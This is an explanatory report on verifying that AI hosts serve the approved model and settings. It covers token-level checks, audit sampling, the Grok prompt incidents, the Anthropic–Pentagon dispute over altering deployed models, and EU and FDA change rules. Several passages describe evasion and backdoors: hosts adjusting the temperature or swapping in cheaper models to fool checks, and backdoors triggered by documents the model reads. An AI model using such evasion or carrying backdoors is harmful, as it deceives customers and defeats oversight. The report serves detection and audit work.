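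Karvonen and colleagues object that one limit for all models is too coarse to detect compression. Their experiments suggest that the fingerprint is sound and the limit is the problem, because a classifier they trained on TOPLOC's fingerprints detected four-bit copies from relatively few tokens.

A fingerprint doesn't show which model chose the words. As with FlashProve's looser rule, D could write the summary with a cheaper model and run the approved one only over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost D as much as it hoped to save. That seems too strong, since they also say that a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one, so D could still save money if the cheaper model was cheap enough.

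Their method Token-DiFR checks the choice of words as well. Serving programs such as vLLM choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so if D and F use the same seed, they should choose the same token. In tests, over 98% of tokens matched. When they don't match, F measures how far D's token fell short. In this invented example the temperature is 1 (at other temperatures, F multiplies the random number by the temperature):

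| Candidate | F's score | Random number | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0 |
| nightly | 1.60 | 0.79 | 2.39 | 0.01 |
| weekly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

Rounding can explain the difference if the word in D's summary is "nightly", but if it is "weekly", something else is probably wrong. F caps extreme shortfalls, averages the shortfalls over many tokens, and compares the result with results from set-ups it knows are configured as claimed.

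D only has to record the seed, which vLLM already accepts as a standard setting. At temperature 0, sampling uses no random numbers, so F doesn't need a seed and can test any host of an open model today.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. They measured detection with thresholds that would flag an honest host at most 1% of the time.

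| Change at the host | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to four bits | About 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to eight bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but unreliable for one model on mixed hardware |

The exception in the last row was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model. When the honest examples came from two kinds of GPU, they varied enough to hide the small temperature change. The test worked again when F's hardware and software matched D's.

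Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide what counted as honest. For this model, one genuine serving program differed from the others about as much as eight-bit compression of the stored results did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. F and D would have to settle what counts as honest before testing.

If D won't share seeds, F can use its own copy of the model to measure how improbable D's tokens are. This test needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes, such as compression, and D can evade it by adjusting the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues tuned a compressed model so that its average improbability matched the original's, the test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

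### How many replies to check

F can re-run a random sample of the summaries, just as E can demand proofs for only a sample. Suppose D uses another model for 5% of E's requests, and F recognises every swapped reply it checks. The chance that 60 random checks all miss is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so F catches at least one swapped reply about 95% of the time. The result is almost the same whether E has 10,000 summaries or a million.

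Recognition is rarely perfect. If D swaps a share *s* of the replies and F recognises a swapped one with probability *r*, then *n* checks expose D with probability 1 − (1 − *sr*)^*n*. With *s* at 5%:

| Swapped replies that F recognises | Chance of exposing D with 60 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |

Going by Karvonen and colleagues' figures, a 300-token summary is long enough to recognise four-bit compression but too short for the subtler changes, which take thousands of tokens to detect. F could average over many summaries, but if D altered only 5% of them, the unaltered ones would hide most of the effect.

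If F wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, 60 checks of an honest host will produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time. Requiring three flagged replies before accusing D would cut the chance of a false accusation to about 2%, but it would also cut F's chance of catching D if it swaps 5% of replies from 95% to about 58%, even if F recognizes every swapped reply it checks. F would do better to treat a single flag as a reason to check several hundred more replies.

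D mustn't know in advance which replies F will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a working example, in which a model's developers paid the operators of untrusted computers to generate text for its training. The developers used TOPLOC to check random batches, up to 100 times as fast as the computers generated them, and penalised invalid work. Because the operators couldn't predict the checks, the safest way to earn the reward was to do the work honestly every time.

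For the summariser, E should keep its own copies of the notes and summaries and pick the sample itself. If D kept the only log, it could leave out or replace the replies from the cheaper model. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on logging a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely, so that someone can later sample and recompute them.

### When the customer can't get the weights

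Anyone with enough hardware can make a trusted copy of an open model, but the customer of a closed model can't. Song points out that re-running a reply requires the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed, and that such a customer never has all of these.

A customer of a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own, as *Real Money, Fake Models* does. If the developer is also the host, the customer can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a way to detect changes. This comparison would not reveal a cheaper model that the company had used from the start, because the earlier and later replies would match.

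*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for evidence in reasoning summaries, the short accounts of a model's hidden reasoning that some services show their users. This method uses only what a service already displays, but the provider controls that text.

An auditor with access could do much more. If B keeps its weights private, it could lend F a copy under a confidentiality agreement or let F use one on a sealed machine. E would give F a random sample of notes and summaries, D would supply the seeds, and F would regenerate the summaries and report the result without revealing the weights. B could also run the check itself, since it has the weights and its reputation suffers if D serves a worse model. But E would then have to show B the sampled notes, which patients may not have agreed to.

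F must make sure that it has the approved copy. A company that both develops and hosts the model could give F the cheaper model it is secretly running, and every reply would pass. F should compare its copy's digest with the digest of the version that outside evaluators tested.

F also needs D's system prompt and chat template. Without them, F's copy would calculate different probabilities from D's and could flag an honest reply.

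## Changing a live system without changing its weights: the Grok prompt incidents

D could edit the system prompt the day after F tests its service, and the digest of the weights would stay the same. Something similar happened in public at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on his social network X. In February, May and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions or to the code around them altered its replies.

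### Three changes to Grok

In February, an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI reversed the change after X users pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. He also said that code reviewers had missed it, eWeek reports, so xAI had some kind of review.

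At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, according to an xAI statement that Neowin reproduces. Grok then began steering answers on other subjects towards "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process, but didn't identify them.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok bot, and the update unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that it observed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. By that timeline, Grok stayed online until about 3 p.m., at least three hours after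 xAI noticed the problem.

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A line in the system prompt | The prompt of the reply bot | Code that added old instructions |
| Who changed it | An employee, without asking anyone | An unnamed person who got round the review | xAI, in a software update |
| What gave it away | Users read the prompt | Grok's replies | Grok's replies |
| How long it lasted | "Briefly", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* | Several hours, also according to Platformer | 16 hours |

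Musk explained the July incident differently. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model (the underlying weights). This does not fit well with xAI's account, though both could be partly right if the old instructions triggered something the model had learned in training. Musk had also announced an improved Grok on 4 July, three days before the code update.

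xAI could separate these causes by running the same posts through the old and new code with the same weights, then repeating the test with the earlier weights. Its users have neither the code nor the weights, so they have to take the company's word for it.

### What publishing a prompt proves

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

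The July incident came less than eight weeks later. A stricter review of prompts might not have prevented it, because the fault was in the code. The monitoring team should have helped, but the bot still ran for 16 hours. Lawmakers asked xAI in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which of the promised checks it had put in place. After July, xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and was publishing the new prompt.

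Outsiders caught the February change by reading the prompt, and a public history of prompt edits would make such changes easier to catch. But readers can't confirm that the service uses the published text. xAI could publish one prompt and run another, or publish an edit days after making it. Its code could also add instructions to the published text before the model sees it. This needn't be deliberate, since the July update added instructions by accident.

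A user can ask the chatbot to recite its prompt and compare the answer with the published version, but this is a weak test because the model may invent or omit lines, and a dishonest host could instruct it to recite the public version. Grok's February prompt contained an instruction never to display the prompt, although Babuschkin said xAI kept its prompts open. He said the instruction was meant to prevent Grok from accidentally including the prompt in replies, according to The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025).

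Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, warned that publishing the prompt could be "transparency theater" that ends as soon as it embarrasses Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to news, regulators or their own executives, and to keep audit trails for its outputs. Both measures would help, but they also depend on the company being honest. Evidence that the running service uses the published prompt has to include the prompt's digest, either in a hardware attestation or in a proof whose commitment covers the prompt, as in Song's design.

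### How D could control its settings

D could start by requiring two people to approve every change to the prompt, filters, sampling settings and tool permissions. The May incident shows that a written rule isn't enough, so D's servers have to refuse any configuration without valid signatures from two approvers, neither of whom wrote the change. Stopping February's change would also have required the approvers to read the new line before signing.

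The approvers sign a numbered list of digests for the whole set of settings, much as C signs a list of files. Suppose an engineer at D deletes the line that asks for every drug and its dose (the digests are again invented):

| Setting | Version 14 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2b7d | 9e41 |
| Filters | c870 | c870 |
| Sampling settings | 11fa | 11fa |
| Tool permissions | 6d03 | 6d03 |
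| Root | 47be | a2c5 |
| Valid approvals | 2 | 0 |

The servers reject version 15 and keep running version 14. If D had approved version 15 and later regretted it, one engineer could safely switch back to version 14, because two people had already approved it. This matters at night, when a second approver may be asleep.

But D has to withdraw prompt versions it no longer wants, as B does with old manifests. Otherwise, somebody could bring back a prompt that D abandoned a year ago. xAI's old instructions may well have been properly approved when they were new.

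D should also compute the prompt's digest from the text that reaches the model. If D hashes only the prompt file, it won't notice code that adds a paragraph afterwards. The software can leave a marked gap for the medical note and hash everything around it. The date and other details that change between requests need gaps too, and D has to limit what may go into them, or somebody could insert an instruction there.

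### What E could see

E needs a change log that D can't edit without E noticing. Each entry would give the version number, the root, the time, the settings that changed and the reason. To keep the prompt private, D can publish a commitment to it and let F read the text. D could also attach the version number to every summary, so that E knows which summaries to recheck after a mistake.

In May 2025, Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether this was connected to the unauthorised prompt, but according to the lawmakers' letter, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. A prompt version number on the reply would have shown which prompt Grok was using, though not whether the prompt caused the answer.

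E can learn about a change from a log, but may prefer not to receive the change until F has tested it. D can allow this by offering dated versions. E's software can then request "summariser-2026-03-14" instead of the newest version, which is called pinning, and D keeps serving the March version while F tests the June one.

E has to ask what the date covers. If it fixes only the weights, D can still edit the prompt or the filters, and pinning would not have prevented the February and May changes to Grok. A pinned version should fix every setting in the table above, plus the tokenizer, chat template, number format and serving software. D can't promise never to change the serving software, because it may have to repair a security hole the day it is found, but it can promise to log the repair and have F repeat its tests soon afterwards. D also can't keep every old version running forever, so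 the contract should state how much notice E gets before D withdraws one. Pinning is only a promise by D, so E still needs F or some technical evidence to check that D keeps it.

D should also set up an alert for any server whose settings differ from the approved version. A program that compares digests every minute can catch this almost at once, however rarely the change affects a reply. Reading the replies takes longer. If a bad prompt spoils one summary in 200 and D's staff read 100 random summaries an hour, they have a 39% chance of finding a bad one in the first hour. The chance reaches 95% after six hours.

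Digest alerts miss changes that D has approved by mistake. xAI didn't call July's code update unauthorised, so the running software may have matched what the company meant to install. To catch such faults, D has to run F's test notes on each new version before releasing it, then move customers over gradually while somebody reads the replies. D should test the complete system, because the old instructions and the new code might each look fine alone.

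### Whether Anthropic could alter Claude on military networks

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a related worry that Anthropic might alter its model Claude on government networks. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

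In a court filing that month, the government said that Anthropic could try to disable its technology or change the model's behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic denied this. Newsday reported that in April the company told an appeals court it can't manipulate Claude once it is running on classified military networks.

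The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. After Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. A monitoring filter in the government version, Claude Gov, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the filter can't affect the model. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies test before approving it for use.

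This is essentially a pinned version with an acceptance test. The description comes largely from a sworn declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, so it isn't independent. But the government, which uses these networks and could examine them, offered nothing to contradict it. By late March the government had stopped pressing the claim about interference during an operation and was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

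| Question | Government's position | Anthropic's position | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic alter or switch off a deployed model? | Yes at first; later, that this wasn't its true concern | No | Digests of the files at approval and today, access and network logs, and a trial run with every outside connection cut |
| Could a new version contain a hidden fault? | Yes, Anthropic might poison it | The department tests every new model first | Training records and tests could reduce the doubt but not remove it |
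| Does Claude Gov refuse tasks that the contract forbids? | Training can build in refusals | The contract's limits are only on paper, and Anthropic can't enforce them technically | Running those tasks on the exact version in use |

The department could answer the first question within days. Comparing digests would show whether the weights had changed, and cutting the connections would show whether the model depends on a signal from Anthropic. The logs would show whether anyone at the company had an account that could reach the servers.

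The second question is harder, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. A backdoor can also work without any connection to the model's maker, because the trigger could be in a document the model reads. The government's worry is therefore technically reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of a model whose training the buyer can't inspect. The California court found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic in particular would plant a backdoor, and noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

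A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation made under the other law. In April it had asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, says the government had by then abandoned the claim about deployed models. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

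The two laws explain much of the difference. The law at issue in California covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court decided that openly training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks.

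The courts also described the facts differently. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The California order, however, treats the usage policy as purely contractual. Testing Claude Gov on the forbidden tasks would show whether it refuses them now, but not what a future version would do.

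Refusals by a different version of Claude wouldn't answer the question. The government's briefs in California repeatedly mentioned Claude's refusal of prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, which has different safeguards. Recording which version produced each refusal would separate the commercial model's refusals from those of the version at issue.

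Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling, arguing that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

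## Who must verify under the law: the EU AI Act and the FDA's change plans

In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, two courts had to judge what a supplier might do to a model after delivery. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets out in advance who is responsible for a changed system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets a maker agree future changes with it before the device goes on sale. To apply both sets of rules to the summariser, suppose B sells it under its own name, pays C and D as suppliers, and tells hospitals to use the summaries when deciding drug doses.

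### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act places most duties on a system's provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the provider is B. Hospital E, which uses the system under its own authority, is a deployer and has lighter duties.

The strictest rules cover only high-risk systems. Software that is a medical device is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. A summariser meant only to tidy paperwork might not be a medical device, but one meant for dosing decisions probably is. B's sales material counts as evidence of what the system is for.

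Another company can take over B's role by changing the system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists the ways this can happen. The cases below are invented.

| Change | New provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E puts its own name on the summariser | E | It rebrands a high-risk system |
| D deletes the prompt line that asks for doses | D, if the change is a substantial modification | It modifies a high-risk system |
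| C switches to a much cruder compression after the assessment | C, on the same condition | It modifies a high-risk system |
| E turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for choosing doses | E | It gives the system a new, high-risk purpose |
| A device maker sells the summariser as a safety component of its own product | The device maker | The product carries its name |

When someone else becomes the provider of a system, B stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that B must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. In the fourth case, the chatbot's maker can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

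D could become the provider in the second case without realising it, and B might never find out. If a patient then gets a wrong dose, B will blame D's prompt and D will blame B's model. The law sets out who is responsible, but a court can decide this only if someone can establish which prompt was running that day.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment (the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements), and if it affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, which reproduces the rule, this applies even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system, so D's hosted service is not exempt.

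The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A digest can reveal that something changed, but somebody has to test the changed system to decide whether the change was substantial. If D installs a security fix, the measurement of its serving software changes, although the summaries may stay as good as before. Deleting one line of the prompt could make the system unsafe, even though it leaves every weight intact.

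Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption is for systems that "continue to learn" after release, which the recital describes as adapting automatically. It may not cover B's summariser, which doesn't learn while hospitals use it. B retrains it at its own offices and ships a new version in June.

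B would therefore do better to rely on the general definition, which excludes any change that B foresaw or planned in the original assessment. On that reading, the June version needs no new assessment if the March documentation described the retraining, the tests and the limits. The narrower exemption leaves some doubt, because Parliament had little reason to add a special rule for learning systems if planned changes never count as substantial. B should get the assessor's view before relying on this reading.

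### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A's base model can do many different tasks, so it is a general-purpose AI model, and the Act sets separate duties for providers of such models. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't address who is responsible for a model after someone fine-tunes it. The Commission addressed this gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

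A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission assumes such a change when the modifier uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

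Suppose A trained its base with 3 × 10^24 operations and B fine-tuned it with 10^22. The threshold is a third of A's figure:

3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 = 10^24

B used 1% of that, so it isn't the provider of a new model. B's fine-tune is still large. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so A's figure would correspond to a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. B's 10^22 operations would then be enough to train that model on about 33 billion tokens, or 33 million notes of 1,000 tokens each.

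If B doesn't know A's figure, it should first try to estimate it. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission describes one method based on the hardware used and another based on the model's architecture. If B can't make an estimate either, it uses a fixed substitute:

| What B knows about the base model | Threshold | B's fine-tune as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| A used 3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 | 1% |
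| Figure unknown, no systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 | 30% |
| Figure unknown, systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.3% |

B stays below all three thresholds. In the second row, however, the threshold is 30 times as strict because B doesn't know the real figure. If B used 5 × 10^22 operations next year, it would become a model provider under the fallback, even though it would be far below the limit based on the real figure. B therefore has a reason to ask A for that figure.

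Cursor would probably have exceeded the threshold. If only a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from its base, as Robinson said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as training the base did, or nine times the threshold. Cursor's duties as a model provider would still be limited to the modification, according to Orrick's summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), which adds that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. If A trains its own model further, the result legally remains the same model, however much computation A uses and even if every digest changes.

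The amount of computation used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. The backdoored model that ProjectDiscovery made with a rented GPU would fall far below any of these thresholds, and altering a chat template takes almost no computation. Lowering the thresholds would burden thousands of harmless fine-tuners and still miss altered templates.

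B still has its duties as provider of the medical summariser, because those depend on what it sells and for what purpose, while the one-third rule concerns the model. B could leave A's weights unchanged, add a prompt, and still be the provider of a high-risk medical system.

### What A has to hand over

B needs information from A to meet those duties. Annex XII of the Act lists what a model provider must give companies that build systems on its model, according to the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). It includes permitted uses, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, the licence, the software versions needed, and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't include a digest or a signature, so A could comply fully and B still couldn't tell whether the weights it downloaded are the ones described.

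Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This requirement covers suppliers of models, services and processes, including A, C and D. B can use the agreement to get what the annex lacks, such as A's signed digests, C's calibration file and D's change log. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms for some of these agreements, but using them will be voluntary.

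If A publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence and the model poses no systemic risk, A doesn't owe B the Annex XII information. The duty to make a written agreement also has an open-source exemption, but that exemption explicitly excludes general-purpose models. So A might owe B an agreement about information while having no general duty to supply the Annex XII information. It is also unclear how a company that lets anyone download its weights could make agreements with users it doesn't know about.

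The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended existing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover to breaches of two cooperation duties in Article 25. These are the duty to make the written agreement and the original provider's duty to help a company that takes over its role.

### Who can demand access

| Who asks | What they can get | Main limit |
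|---|---|---|
| Hospital E | Instructions for use, including changes planned in advance | Anything more has to be in the contract |
| Notified body | Technical documentation and data sets, further tests, and the model's parameters | Parameters only if other means have failed |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and source code | Source code only if other checks have failed |
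| Commission's AI Office | Information about A's model, and access to it for an evaluation | Full powers over a finished system only in certain cases |

E relies on the summaries every day but has the weakest rights. E's auditor, F, has no rights of its own, so E's contract with B must give F access and require B to obtain the same access from D.

A notified body is a private or public organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For medical devices, the Omnibus makes the Act's requirements part of the ordinary device assessment and applies the Act's rules on quality management. Under those rules, set out in SpringLex's *Annex 7*, the provider must tell the notified body about intended changes to its quality system, and the body examines them. It also visits periodically to audit that system. During these audits it can choose to run more tests on the AI.

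Market surveillance authorities are the national agencies that police products already on sale. According to the law firm CMS, they can obtain B's documentation and its training and test data. The rule, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also lets them see the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other evidence has proved insufficient. A prompt or a weight file may not count as source code, so an authority that wants to compare digests would be safer requesting them as documentation or as part of a test.

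If the authority finds that A has the missing information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Under the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office must then pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over some finished systems. The AI Office can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, make the company keep data, and enter the company's offices in the EU. These powers cover systems built into very large online platforms, so the AI Office could presumably use them on Grok on X if it suspected a breach of the Act. They also cover systems whose maker built the underlying model, unless the system is a medical device or belongs to another regulated product. National authorities would therefore supervise the summariser even if A and B were the same company.

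### The dates after the Omnibus

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

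B has until August 2028 to meet the Act's high-risk duties, but EU medical-device law already applies. The duties in Article 25 start on the same date as the rest of the high-risk chapter, so C and D can't become providers of the high-risk summariser before then.

If B puts the summariser on the market before August 2028, it can go on selling that type of system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A public hospital may count as a public authority, in which case B would have to comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption gives B a reason to leave an old model in service, even if a retrained one would make fewer mistakes. B also has a reason to keep old digests, since it may have to show in 2029 that it still sells the 2028 design.

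The Commission may reduce some of these duties for medical devices. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where medical-device law and similar laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit parts of the Act, including Article 25.

### How the FDA's change plans work

In the United States, a device maker ordinarily needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model twice a year could spend much of its time waiting for FDA decisions. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

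The FDA's guidance on change plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it wants to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

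If the FDA regulated the summariser as a device, B's plan might have these effects:

| What B wants to do | Does it need a new submission? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new notes from the same kinds of ward | No, if the new version passes the tests in the plan |
| Use a compression format listed in the plan | No, if the compressed file passes |
| Reword the system prompt | Only if the plan leaves such edits out and they could significantly affect safety |
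| Release a version that failed its tests | Yes, because the plan doesn't cover it |
| Summarise X-ray images as well | Yes, because this changes the intended use |

The pass mark has to be strict enough that an inadequate model is unlikely to pass by luck. Suppose B must show that fewer than 1% of summaries omit a dose, and it tests 300 notes that it didn't use in training. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no omissions would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so finding none is decent evidence that the rate is lower. But if B trained ten versions with a true rate of 1% and tested each on a fresh set of 300 notes, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require B to report the failed ones.

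Caption Guidance is a real device with such a plan. The software helps nurses and other staff without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress passed the new law. In its January 2021 action plan for AI software, the agency pointed out that the manufacturer, Caption Health, had used a change plan to cover future modifications. Writing a plan for the summariser would be harder. Experts can agree fairly easily on whether an ultrasound image is usable, but a summary can go wrong in far more ways than a fixed set of tests will cover.

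Both regimes reward a company for planning its changes, but the FDA's rule is clearer for B because it applies whether or not the software learns by itself after release, and because the agency that approved the plan would also enforce it.

### Does anyone have to check what is running?

Neither regime expressly requires anyone to prove that the running configuration is the one that was assessed. Both rely mainly on the maker's declarations and records, which inspectors can examine.

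| | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews planned changes | For medical devices, usually a notified body | The FDA |
| What shows that a change followed the plan | Technical documentation and test reports | The maker's quality-system records |
| Who can check afterwards | Notified bodies and national authorities | FDA inspectors |
| Express duty to prove what is running | None | None |

In the EU, B must draw up a declaration of conformity for the system and keep it for ten years, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. Responsible staff must sign and date the test reports, but the reports needn't contain the digest of the version tested. A notified body could therefore have a genuine report without knowing which file it describes.

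Some duties come closer to a technical check. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, and to log events automatically. B might well use signatures and digest alerts to meet the first requirement. But D isn't an outsider in the usual sense, and a log of requests doesn't necessarily record which prompt or weights were used to answer them. E must also monitor how the system works, and can do so only by reading the summaries.

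The FDA goes slightly further on cybersecurity. Makers of connected devices must give the agency a list of software components, similar to an AI bill of materials, and its guidance recommends that devices check the signatures on software before running it. The guidance is written mainly for program code, so B would have to extend these practices to weights, prompts and sampling settings.

### The case for requiring technical proof

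B can sign its declaration in good faith while D runs something else. xAI's July update restored old instructions by accident, so even an honest declaration made the day before would have been useless. Under the Act, who counts as the provider, whether a modification is substantial and whether an old system keeps its exemption also depend on what changed and when. If the only evidence is a log that D can rewrite, then D, the company with the most to hide, controls the answers.

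Parts of the remedy are easy to carry out. Hashing a prompt and a page of settings takes a fraction of a second, and D can hash the weights when it loads them. Requiring these steps would cost B and D far less than the conformity assessment.

The objections are stronger against the more ambitious methods. TEE.fail showed that anyone who can open D's server may be able to forge the hardware's evidence, and FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt. A law that required either method today would exclude many small hosts and tie hospitals to a few chip makers. It could also delay urgent security fixes if every change needed new approval before the server could start. Regulators usually prefer to specify the result and let the company choose the method, partly because methods quickly become outdated.

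Proof of a model's identity is also only as useful as the assessment behind it. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and colleagues criticise the Act for relying on procedures from other product laws. They argue that the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately account for risks specific to AI, and question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

The strongest case is therefore for a modest duty. D would record the digest of every part of the configuration in a log it can't secretly rewrite, and an outsider would compare that log with the assessed version. D could still log one model and run another, so F would still have to test samples of the replies. But the comparison would reveal accidental changes, and a dishonest host would have to falsify its records rather than keep none.

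An auditor could be the outsider. Illinois requires audits starting in 2028, but an audit helps here only if the auditor compares the running configuration with the assessed one. If D runs a cheaper model on 5% of days, an auditor who inspects the servers on one randomly chosen day has a 5% chance of catching it. The auditor would learn much more by checking a year's log and a sample of replies from across the year.

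The EU could introduce the comparison without amending the Act again. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request technical standards for companies that must meet both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices. Following such a standard is voluntary, but a company that follows an officially listed one is presumed to comply. If the standard required digests in both B's technical documentation and D's logs, a notified body could compare the two lists.
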